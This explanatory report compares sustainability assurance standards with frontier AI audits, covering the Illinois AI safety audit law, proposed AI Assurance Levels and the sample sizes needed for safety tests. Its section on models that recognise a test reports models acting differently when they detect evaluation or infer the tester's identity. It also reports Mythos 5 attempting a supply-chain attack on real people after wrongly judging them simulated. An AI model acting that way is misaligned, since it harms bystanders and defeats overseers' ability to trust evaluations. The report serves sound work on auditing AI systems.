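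A provider could find no errors in the arithmetic behind each figure even if the figure's definition is unsuitable, so it has to judge the definition before the number. International standards list five characteristics of suitable criteria, which ICAEW and the IAASB explain in similar terms.

| Criteria should be | Meaning | How a definition of "responsible" wheat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | They help users make decisions | Retailers want to know about pesticides, which the code of conduct ignores |
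| Complete | They omit nothing that could affect the conclusion | Open-market purchases disappear from the total |
| Reliable | Different competent providers would get similar results | The code asks for "good practice" without defining it |
| Neutral | They are free from bias | The company stops requiring certificates after a bad year |
| Understandable | Users can grasp the main points | A single score blends wheat, packaging and wages |

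Users must also have access to the criteria, or they won't know which of the three percentages they are looking at. The requirements are the same for limited and reasonable assurance, so a company can't make up for a poor definition by buying limited assurance, which is less demanding.

The source of the criteria affects how much work the provider has to do. If they come from a law, or from a recognised body that developed them through an open process, the IAASB allows the provider to presume they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. When a company has written its own criteria, the provider should ask why it needed them, how it developed them and whether it considered what users want to know. Companies may choose definitions that flatter them, sometimes without meaning to. The guide also treats a company's changes to a recognised standard as a possible sign of bias if its competitors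 have not made similar changes.

A company may improve its criteria over time if it has a good reason and discloses the change. But the provider should examine a new definition more closely if it removes bad news from the report.

### Estimates, targets and other companies' data

A figure can meet good criteria and still be imprecise. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company reports what share of a community its hygiene training has reached. In the first year, the company multiplies the number of people who enrolled by the average family size. With invented numbers, 1,000 enrolments and an average family of four give 4,000 people, or 20 per cent of a town of 20,000. The next year, the enrolment forms ask whether a relative has already attended and how many people at home heard about the training. If another 1,000 enrolments turn out to have reached 2,500 people, the result is 12.5 per cent.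 The percentage is lower because the company has improved its method, even though enrolment is unchanged. Both estimates can satisfy the criteria as long as the company tells readers how it made them.

A target such as "net zero by 2040" is harder to assure, because there is no evidence yet of what will happen in 2040. The provider can check that the board adopted the target, that the plan is internally consistent and that the company has disclosed its assumptions. A clean conclusion would then apply to the company's account of its plan, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast that the company will succeed.

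Other businesses often hold the evidence for supply-chain data. The manufacturer doesn't have the fertiliser records of every farm that grew its wheat. It can arrange for the provider to visit suppliers, or the provider can use another firm's assurance report on them. Without either, the manufacturer may have to estimate emissions from industry averages, and then the figure won't change if a supplier halves its emissions.

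Some subjects are unsuitable for assurance, however careful the provider is. The IAASB's guide contrasts a company's greenhouse gas emissions, which have accepted definitions and methods, with its effect on global temperature, which nobody can separate from the effects of other causes. "The safety of our AI" can also be too broad a subject unless the parties narrow it down.

### Four subjects of AI assurance

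An AI assurance provider can examine a written claim, a management system, controls in operation or a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer announces that it tests every new model before release for the ability to help with biological weapons. The provider could treat this as a written claim and compare the dates in the test records with the release dates. A clean conclusion would establish that the tests took place on time, but they might still have been too easy, and the developer might have been willing to release a model with worrying results.

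If the developer instead obtains a certificate for its management system, usually under ISO 42001, customers learn that the developer has a routine for handling risks, but not whether staff followed it for last month's release. To check that, a provider has to test the controls in operation. It might sample ten of the year's releases and check that the right manager saw the test results and signed off on each one, and that the filter for dangerous requests stayed on. The developer could pass this examination even if any determined attacker could get around the filter.

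Only tests of the model's behaviour show what the model does, and their results apply to the version and safeguards tested. If a provider draws 3,000 requests at random and the model handles all of them safely, the provider can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still mishandle up to about 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and it does not show whether the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

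### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York have comparable laws that don't require an audit, according to the law firm Cooley.

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". To qualify, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties under the Act.

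The Act is about catastrophic risk, meaning the foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A hiring model that discriminates against thousands of applicants is therefore outside this definition.

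From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its protection of unreleased models against theft and its handling of risks from internal use. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

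The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, the methods used and the information reviewed. The Act limits the audit to "this Section", which covers the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The required audit therefore doesn't cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although Cooley describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act.

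An auditor can check some of this directly against the law, such as whether the framework addresses all ten subjects and whether the developer published a material change within 30 days. But the developer must also comply with its framework, and it writes those criteria itself. The Act neither sets danger thresholds nor requires the auditor to judge whether the developer's own thresholds are strict enough. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), which supports the law, accepts this as a modest starting point because experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

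A weakness of checking developers against their own promises is that a strict promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose Developer A promises to withhold any model that raises beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points, while Developer B promises "appropriate safeguards where necessary". If both release models that raise the success rate by 12 points, A's auditor has to report a deviation, but B may get a clean report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites a real example of vague wording, "we may also solicit external expert input", and argues that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

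An auditor who followed the IAASB's approach would have grounds to reject B's promise as unreliable, since two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about it. But the Act requires only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and doesn't name any. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that frontier AI has no accepted standard for a rigorous audit. Technology trade groups opposed the bill partly for this reason. The NYU centre replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods and that the law will encourage people to do so. That seems right, but methods alone won't give developers a reason to write precise commitments. Pressure may come from readers, who will at least be able to compare the published frameworks.

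The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may forbid copying and restrict note-taking, or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

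Unlike the White House accord, the Act requires publication. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not remove information just to avoid embarrassment, which is consistent with the IAASB's view that criteria may be unsuitable if they let a company hide information to protect its reputation. But the developer makes the redactions, and the Act entitles the two state offices only to a redacted version, even if they ask for the report.

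A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The audit report may matter more than the fine, since Cooley warns that it could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits.

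### Models that change after the audit

An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, which can change within months. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was undergoing government tests in July 2026, version 5.1 was out by 9 September, and Anthropic had published a technical report on version 5.2 by mid-November. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, for the first time. AISI's findings on Mythos 5 may still have applied to 5.1, but without new tests nobody outside Anthropic could be sure.

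In Illinois, a developer that deploys a "substantially modified" model must publish a new transparency report but doesn't need a new audit. The developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Vietnam's AI law is stricter on this point. According to Cooley, it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. An assurance provider can reduce confusion about what its assessment covers by naming the exact version and safeguards it examined. Customers then have to find out whether they are still using that version, which many online services don't make easy.

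### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can accurately measure how a model answers the test's own questions and still mislead readers about what happens when people use the model. UK AISI's RealityTest benchmark measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. When people asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed this at rates ranging from 8 to 92 per cent. The wording of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 per cent. In ambiguous situations, only 31 per cent of people asked directly.

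If a provider tested these models with fifty similar questions, the resulting ranking might tell customers little about their own conversations. Lawmakers can also define an audit too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

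The gap is widest for catastrophic risks, because no provider can let a catastrophe happen to measure the model's contribution. Providers have to use substitutes, such as virology questions or attacks on a practice network. The scores may overstate the danger if the real task also needs rare materials or manual skill, or understate it if attackers are more persistent than the testers or have better tools.

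### Models that recognise a test

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. Newer models do this too, and Anthropic now looks for signs of it in their internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the company's results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

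A model may take the possibility of a test into account and still do what it would have done anyway, so this doesn't mean that 43 per cent of the results were wrong. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

Models may also react to who is testing them. Some software shows the model the user's email address. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and report lower confidence about their own behaviour, when they inferred that the user was a known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told Krywko that the effects were small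 on average, but that newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised someone. A provider could test through an ordinary customer's account, although models can identify some people from their writing style alone.

A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Mythos 5 had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust) on real people unconnected to the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

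The incident makes it harder to excuse a bad test result by saying the model knew nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A good result is still hard to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Evaluators can't count on other evidence to settle the question, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

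One response is to treat a model's ability to recognise tests as a source of measurement uncertainty. For very uncertain sustainability figures, the IAASB expects criteria to require an explanation of the uncertainty. AI criteria could likewise require a provider to publish, next to a model's score, how often the model appeared to recognise the test and what the provider did about it. Chiodo wants evaluators to sample how models behave when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems, and real use can be sampled only once customers already have the model.

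## Limited and reasonable assurance

Two providers can examine the same figure against the same criteria and do very different amounts of work. International standards recognise two levels of assurance, both borrowed from financial reporting. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with a financial audit and limited assurance with a review, the lighter check that many listed companies buy for their half-year accounts. Most sustainability assurance has been limited. AI assurance has no agreed levels yet, so someone who reads that a firm "audited" a model can't tell how thoroughly the firm checked it.

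### What the provider does at each level

ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 both list the provider's duties for the two levels side by side. The table summarizes the newer standard, ISSA 5000, using the text in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025).

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risk that each disclosure, such as total emissions, is materially wrong | Assess separately the different ways in which each disclosure could be wrong |
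| Understanding controls | Ask staff about the reporting system; examine individual controls only if planning to test them | Ask staff, gather other evidence, and evaluate whether key controls are well designed and in use |
| Tests | Choose procedures that respond to the risks | Do the same, but always test the figures directly where the risk is near the top of the range |
| Unexpected results | Ask management, then consider whether more work is necessary | Ask management and obtain evidence for the answer |
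| Estimates | Check that the method is appropriate and consistent | Test the method, assumptions and data, make an independent estimate, or use evidence from later events |
| Conclusion | Nothing has come to the provider's attention to suggest a material misstatement | In the provider's opinion, the information follows the criteria in all material respects |

For the food manufacturer's emissions, a provider giving reasonable assurance would ask separately whether the total includes every factory, whether the meter readings are accurate and whether the company counted the gas in the right year. Auditors call these implied claims "assertions". A provider giving limited assurance can treat the total as one item and decide, for example, that it is at risk of error because the company recently bought a factory.

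The levels differ most in how the provider responds to a number that looks odd. Suppose the manufacturer's output rose by 12 per cent but its gas use rose by only 1 per cent. The provider asks why, and the energy manager says that the company installed more efficient ovens. In a limited engagement, the provider may stop there if the answer is plausible. In a reasonable engagement, it has to obtain evidence, such as the invoices for the ovens and meter readings from before and after. Its own forecast of the gas use must also be precise enough to reveal a material error. If someone actually left a factory out of the spreadsheet, the provider will probably find out in a reasonable engagement but may not in a limited one.

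In a limited assurance engagement, a provider that believes the information may be materially misstated must keep gathering evidence until it can decide whether it is. But it looks in fewer places than it would for reasonable assurance, so it will notice fewer problems. The rules on fraud also differ, because only reasonable assurance requires the provider to always assume a high risk that managers could override the company's controls.

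The new standard, ISSA 5000, has somewhat raised the minimum work required for limited assurance. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) required the provider to identify areas where a material misstatement was likely and consider how the company prepared the information. ISSA 5000 also requires the provider to assess the risks for each disclosure and learn about the company's wider system of control. The standard is only now coming into force, so it's too early to know whether providers will do noticeably more work.

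Limited assurance covers a wide range. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) puts the lower end just above the point at which the work increases users' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount, and the upper end just below reasonable assurance. There is no minimum amount of testing in response to the risks, although the provider needs enough evidence for its conclusion. One provider might visit ten factories while another telephones head office and compares a few totals with last year's, and both could issue a conclusion with the same wording.

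Readers can distinguish between limited assurance engagements only by reading the summary of work in the provider's report. Under ISAE 3000, this summary is essential to understanding a limited assurance conclusion, and the provider must state in it that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Reasonable assurance also has limits, because the provider tests a selection of items and most of its evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

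A single engagement can combine the two levels. Our manufacturer could buy reasonable assurance for its metered gas and electricity and limited assurance for its scope 3 estimates, for which other companies hold much of the evidence.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple formula to think about how much testing an engagement needs:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the provider gives a clean conclusion despite a material misstatement. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such a misstatement arises. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's own controls then fail to catch it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the provider's tests miss it too. The provider can assess inherent and control risk but can't change them. It adjusts detection risk by doing more or less work.

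Suppose the manufacturer's emissions figure has an inherent risk of 0.8, because the calculation is complicated and the company has just bought a factory. The company's controls catch half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Before the provider starts, the chance of a material error is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the provider wants the total risk to be no more than 5 per cent, it can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, so its tests must catch seven out of eight material errors. If it accepts a total risk of 30 per cent, detection risk can be 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, and its tests need to catch only one in four.

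In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies like this one, 400 would publish a materially wrong figure without assurance. If the companies corrected every error their provider found, 300 would still do so with the lighter testing and 50 with the heavier testing. With either level of testing, the providers would give all 1,000 companies a clean conclusion.

In the example, a control risk of 0.5 is justified only if the provider has evidence that the controls work. If it hasn't tested them, it should cautiously assume that they catch nothing, which raises control risk to 1. It would then need a detection risk of 0.0625 to keep the total risk at 5 per cent, or 0.375 to keep it at 30 per cent. A limited engagement in which the provider tests no controls therefore needs more direct testing than the first calculation suggests.

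These percentages are invented. ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 don't set any. They require the provider to reduce the risk to an "acceptably low level" for reasonable assurance, and to an acceptable but higher level for limited assurance. The American regulator of listed companies' auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), does use 5 per cent, but only as an illustration. Its version of the formula, in *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons miss an error and the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it. With inherent risk at 1, control risk at 0.5 and a 0.3 chance that the comparisons miss an error, the detailed tests can miss one error in three and still leave a total risk of 5 per cent.

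The PCAOB cautions that the model doesn't include every factor that may affect these risks. It is still useful for showing that a provider can make up for weak evidence of one kind with stronger evidence of another. One experienced auditor might put a company's inherent risk at 0.5 and another at 0.8, and nobody could prove either wrong.

### Whether readers notice the difference

Limited assurance would do little harm if readers trusted it appropriately less than reasonable assurance. Experiments suggest that careful readers do trust it less, but the difference may be too small.

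In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics manufacturer's disclosure about its water use. Some participants read a limited assurance report and others a reasonable assurance report, and all then rated their confidence in the disclosure. Both students and auditors were more confident with reasonable assurance. The published test statistics imply that the higher level raised auditors' confidence by roughly 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations and students' by roughly 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the type of sustainability report the company had prepared.

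The students were significantly more confident than the auditors with limited assurance, but the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly with reasonable assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that investors may not understand how much less work limited assurance involves than reasonable assurance.

The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. The test of whether the gap depended on the level of assurance was one-sided and only narrowly significant. The study used auditors' confidence as its benchmark because it had no measure of how often limited assurance misses errors. If auditors are too pessimistic about limited assurance, the students might be right. On the other hand, participants had to answer questions about the assurance report correctly before continuing, so they paid more attention to it than many real investors would. KPMG, which sells assurance at both levels, helped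 to fund the research.

Professional readers also seem to respond to the level of assurance. Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, showed 116 Turkish financial analysts a fictional company's report on its efforts against bribery. The analysts viewed the company more favourably when the report had reasonable rather than limited assurance. It made no significant difference whether the provider was the company's statutory auditor or another large audit firm. This study also excluded people who had misread the key facts about the assurance.

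Members of the public may react differently. In *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) asked 153 Americans, recruited online, to read a fictional company's greenhouse gas report. The emissions were better or worse than the industry average, and the report had limited assurance, reasonable assurance or none. Overall, assurance had no significant effect on how believable people found the report. Readers believed bad news even without assurance, presumably because a company has little reason to invent it. Good news became more believable with limited assurance but, strangely, not with reasonable assurance.

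Only about 25 people read each of the six versions of the report, so chance could explain this odd result. Sheldon and Jenkins still warn that companies could use limited assurance to manage the public's impression of them. They also warn that some readers may believe a report has assurance when it has none.

Earlier studies that Sheldon and Jenkins review don't settle the question. In 2003, Hasan and colleagues found that shareholders could tell a high level of assurance from a moderate one in three of four versions of the moderate report. In 2009, Hodge and colleagues found that the level had no overall effect. In a 2018 experiment by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues, financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance than one with none, perhaps because they wondered why the company hadn't bought a higher level.

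Reports might be clearer if they contrasted the two levels of assurance. Low and Boo found in 2012 that this made it easier for less-informed readers to distinguish the levels. Under the American standards that Sheldon and Jenkins studied, a limited report mentions the higher level, but a reasonable report doesn't mention the lower one, so a member of the public who sees only a reasonable report can't tell from it that it is the stronger kind.

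### Why sustainability assurance stayed limited

Few companies have chosen reasonable assurance when they had a choice. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures for the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Of those that published sustainability reports for 2023, 48 per cent had at least part of them assured, but fewer than 10 per cent chose reasonable assurance. Limited assurance was also more common in 2013, when 32 of 42 assured American reports that used the Global Reporting Initiative's framework had it.

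Reasonable assurance costs more than limited assurance because it takes more hours of testing, and the company may also have to rebuild its data systems first. Checking figures alone can't address some risks, so the provider has to test the company's controls too. For example, if factory managers type accident numbers into a spreadsheet and keep no other record, the provider may have nothing to compare the numbers with. A company in that position could pay more for reasonable assurance and still receive a qualified conclusion.

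Providers also have reasons to be cautious about reasonable assurance. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, both auditors and students thought it exposed the provider to more business risk, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation, than limited assurance did. A provider will presumably charge for that risk or steer a client with poor data towards limited assurance.

The benefits to the buyer are less certain. A company that buys assurance mainly for rating points has little reason to pay for the higher level. Investors say they want it. In a 2022 PwC survey, 75 per cent said that assurance at the same level as the financial statements would do most to increase their confidence in ESG reporting. But PwC sells this service, and the investors were not asked to pay for it separately. In the water experiment, the students saw managers who had chosen reasonable assurance as more credible,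 but the auditors did not.

Laws that made assurance compulsory usually required only limited assurance at first, which gave companies time to improve their data and providers time to train staff. The EU and Australia both planned to require reasonable assurance later, but their policies then diverged.

### The EU's abandoned plan

The EU's 2022 reporting rules required the European Commission to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. The Commission then had to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, after assessing whether moving from limited to reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, removed the requirement for reasonable assurance standards. The only reason given in its preamble is to avoid increasing companies' assurance costs.

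The directive also moved the deadline for the limited assurance standards to 1 July 2027. Companies had complained about the work of assurance providers, and the preamble attributes the companies' problems partly to the lack of common standards.

The same directive cut the number of companies that must report. The earlier rules applied to large companies generally, and to small and medium-sized ones listed on EU markets. Now a company must report only if it has more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, companies that had to report for 2024 but fall below the new thresholds have a transitional exemption for 2025 and 2026. Many companies are therefore no longer required to use the reporting systems they had built or the providers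 they had hired.

Another change would have made reasonable assurance harder to achieve in any case. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can now refuse to give a reporting company more information than is specified in a voluntary standard, and assurance providers are expected to respect this. To give limited assurance on scope 3 emissions, a provider mainly has to check that the company used a suitable estimation method. For reasonable assurance, the provider might want to test data that suppliers can now withhold, although it could still make its own estimate.

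Companies in the EU remain free to buy reasonable assurance. The American figures suggest that few will do so.

### Australia's phased approach

Australian law requires reasonable assurance of all mandatory sustainability reports for financial years beginning on or after 1 July 2030. The AUASB's *ASSA 5010 Timeline for Audits and Reviews of Information in Sustainability Reports* (2025) sets out the steps before then. The law calls limited assurance a "review" and reasonable assurance an "audit".

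In a company's first year of reporting, the auditor reviews its climate governance, its account of climate risks and opportunities, its scope 1 and 2 emissions, and any statement that it has no material climate risks or opportunities. In the second and third years, the auditor reviews every disclosure in the report, and from the fourth year the auditor must audit all of them. Companies begin reporting in three groups, starting with the largest.

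| Group | First reporting year begins between | Review of all disclosures, for years beginning from | Audit of all disclosures, for years beginning from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 2025 and 30 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2028 |
| 2 | 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2029 |
| 3 | 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2030 |

Companies know from the timetable when they will need better records, and a provider that reviews the figures for two or three years can point out weaknesses before they lead to a qualified audit opinion. Companies may also have some disclosures audited early.

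Readers will need to be careful with trends when the level of assurance changes. An auditor that only reviewed last year's figure doesn't have to audit it when it appears again for comparison. Suppose a company reports that its emissions fell from 100,000 to 90,000 tonnes in its first audited year. The auditor will have tested the 90,000 much more thoroughly than the 100,000, so the reduction is less certain than the latest total.

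Australia has an easier task than the EU in one respect, because its mandatory reports are about climate, while European ones also cover subjects such as working conditions and corruption. But auditing every climate disclosure, including estimates and plans, will still be demanding. The directors' institute, AICD (2025), noted in a submission to the AUASB that Australia is one of the first jurisdictions to require reasonable assurance on reports of this kind. It said that directors, auditors and the staff who prepare reports all had significant work to do.

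California and Brazil have also planned to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues report that California's climate law provides for limited assurance of scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030, and that Brazil planned to make the move in 2026. California's choice of scope 1 and 2 emissions seems sensible, since companies can usually trace them to meters and invoices.

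### Whether the higher level is worth its cost

Supporters of reasonable assurance doubt that limited assurance is worth even its lower price. Ceres, an American non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, has argued that limited assurance "is of little value to investors" and may give them false comfort. If investors overestimate it, as the experiments suggest, companies are getting some credibility that the work doesn't justify. A legal deadline for reasonable assurance also gives managers a reason to fix their data. Without one, a company can buy limited assurance every year and never find out whether its controls work.

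Opponents of requiring reasonable assurance can argue that a company with a limited budget might do more good by spending it on meters at its factories than on a provider who tests the estimates it makes without them. Meters would give managers better data for cutting emissions, whereas a stronger opinion mostly helps outside readers. Reasonable assurance may also be unrealistic for a scope 3 figure based on industry averages, because the figure stays uncertain however carefully the provider checks it.

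Nobody seems to have shown which side is right about the costs. Bhaskar and colleagues found that reasonable assurance closed the gap between investors and auditors, but they note that their results don't show whether it is cost-effective. That depends partly on how many more errors the extra work finds, which a later section examines. A reasonable compromise would be to require the higher level for a few important figures that companies can measure well. The EU considered the whole report at once, so the parts that were hardest to audit strengthened the case against raising the level of assurance for the rest.

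### Proposed levels for AI

Frontier AI audits could have a similar problem, because one "audit" might involve a week of testing through a public website and another might involve months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is the proposed starting point for frontier developers generally. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. It requires the auditor to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

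At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research into the missing methods, and want the leading companies to join early trials.

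These levels don't correspond neatly to limited and reasonable assurance. Our manufacturer can ask for limited or reasonable assurance on the same emissions figure, and the two differ in how thoroughly the provider tests it. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 also changes the subject of the audit, from a particular system towards the whole company. An auditor could examine one model very thoroughly and still not meet AAL-2 because it didn't look at how the company makes decisions or protects its models from theft.

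AAL-4 also goes beyond a financial audit. Auditors who give reasonable assurance must consider the risk of fraud, but skilled managers can still deceive them with forged documents or false explanations. The proposal would require auditors of AI companies to rule out such deception, even though the evidence is harder to interpret. That may be a sensible goal if the stakes are high enough, but auditors haven't achieved it in other fields.

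Labels alone won't prevent misunderstanding, because a customer who sees "AAL-1" on a developer's website may not know whether 1 is the best level or the worst. The experiments on sustainability reports suggest that each AI audit report should explain what a higher level would have involved. Brundage and colleagues already want reports to state the level, the scope and the reasoning.

Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois Act specifies a level of assurance. Illinois requires a finding of substantial compliance, which sounds like the positive opinion in reasonable assurance. But the Act names no auditing standard, so the auditor largely decides how much testing to do.

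The large accounting firms have been reluctant to give full assurance of a model itself, and have mostly adapted their reports on controls instead. To give an opinion that a model is safe, a firm would need accepted safety criteria and a version of the model that stays the same long enough to test.

To give reasonable assurance of a model, a firm would also need some idea of the inherent risk. Auditors of financial statements have generations of experience with which figures tend to be wrong and why, but there is no comparable record for frontier models. The firm could offer limited assurance instead. But if a model is dangerous only in rare situations, the firm's noticing nothing wrong in a small number of tests is weak evidence that the model is safe.

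### How many clean tests are enough

Under ideal conditions, it is easy to calculate how much testing a claim about a model needs. Suppose a bank's chatbot must not reveal one customer's details to another. A provider sends it random test requests and finds no leaks. How many requests must the provider send to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a single test comes out clean is 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level of C, the provider wants this to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

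n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and C = 0.95, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so the provider needs 299 clean tests. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | At 70% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,204 | 2,995 |

The PCAOB gives auditors almost the same answer for testing a company's controls. An auditor who can tolerate a 5 per cent rate of lapses and finds none in a sample of 60 may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low.

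The 70 and 95 per cent confidence levels illustrate a lighter and a heavier engagement, but no standard defines limited or reasonable assurance by these figures. At 95 per cent confidence, a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that a chatbot that passes is safe isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common unsafe chatbots are.

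Raising confidence from 70 to 95 per cent takes about two and a half times as many tests, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. To rule out a rate of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, the provider would need about 3 million tests without a failure. For catastrophic failures, even that rate might be too high.

The calculation also assumes that the provider reports every test it ran. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of passing all 120 tests. If the provider runs the full set three times and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. With 299 tests, the chance rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. If one test fails, the provider would need 473 tests in total, with no other failures, to rule out a 1 per cent rate at 95 per cent confidence.

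### Why tests are often not independent

The formula treats each test as independent evidence. A provider checking a company's payments can come close to this by sampling at random from a complete list of them. The PCAOB expects every item in the population to have a chance of selection. Nobody has a complete list of what people will ask a chatbot, so testers write their own questions or generate them with another model.

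Many of these questions will resemble each other. Suppose a provider writes 100 basic requests and produces 30 variations of each by changing names and dates. The resulting 3,000 tests would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent if they were independent. But a chatbot that handles one variation safely will probably handle the other 29 safely too. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample by dividing by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 tests count as only about 194 independent tests. These would rule out a failure rate of roughly 1.5 per cent.

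Tests can also share a hidden fault. If a second model grades the answers and consistently misses a particular kind of leak, adding more tests won't help. If the tested model recognises the test environment, it may behave unusually well in all 3,000 trials. Random grading errors are less serious because the provider can allow for them by running more tests. A grader that misses half of all leaks at random roughly doubles the number needed, from 299 to 598 in the earlier example.

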